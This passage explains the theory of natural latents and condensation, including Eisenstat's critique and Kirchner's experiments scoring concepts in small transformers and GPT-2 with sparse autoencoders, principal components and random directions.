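If the latents in both models concern clearly different sets of observables, they should match one to one across the models. Without that separation, the guarantee is only that a small number of latents in one model determine each latent in the other. For example, one can summarize a long random walk by recording its position at a few cut points, then at points between those, and so on. Two people who choose different cut points will have no matching latents, but a few fine-grained positions from one scheme nearly determine a coarse-grained position in the other.

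Eisenstat regards the dice as artificial and wants more natural examples. Even a picture of a tree is difficult for the theory, because one may need to see the branches to locate the tree, yet the tree's position and the shape of a branch are supposed to be separate concepts. The theory handles this well if trees are much larger than branches, and less well if they are close in size. He also wanted to know how the new conditions relate to the original score. A later proof partly answers this by showing that a low score implies the recovery and independence conditions, and that a strengthened version of those conditions implies a low score.

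### Scoring language models

In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner tried to compute condensation's central quantity on trained networks, using small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. No one has yet published a similar attempt for natural latents.

Kirchner took 50,000 short sequences, recorded each network's internal state at the last token, and used three methods to split these states into candidate concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the states vary most. The third method used random directions as a control. Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, assigned it to the token positions with which it shared information, and calculated how many bits it saved compared with storing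 each token separately.

On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. Each concept was present 15% of the time, and the score was best when the features were also active 15% of the time, although nobody had supplied that rate. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder again did best and the random directions worst, but the gaps were smaller. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

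The ranking of the methods changed on a task in which the first of five random words was repeated and GPT-2 had to continue with the second. The shared concept was now a choice among 50 words, which takes 5.6 bits to specify. Kirchner allowed each method four features. The autoencoder's features picked out individual words and were each active about 2% of the time, so together they could carry at most 0.6 bits. The principal components performed clearly better. They were each active about 20% of the time and could together carry up to 2.9 bits.

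These results depend on many choices, including treating token positions as the observables. On random passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing the tokens separately. Kirchner called the score "an eval metric, not evidence that concepts are real", because the experiment did not test the agreement theorem. One could test the theorem by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they assign the same concepts to the same tokens.
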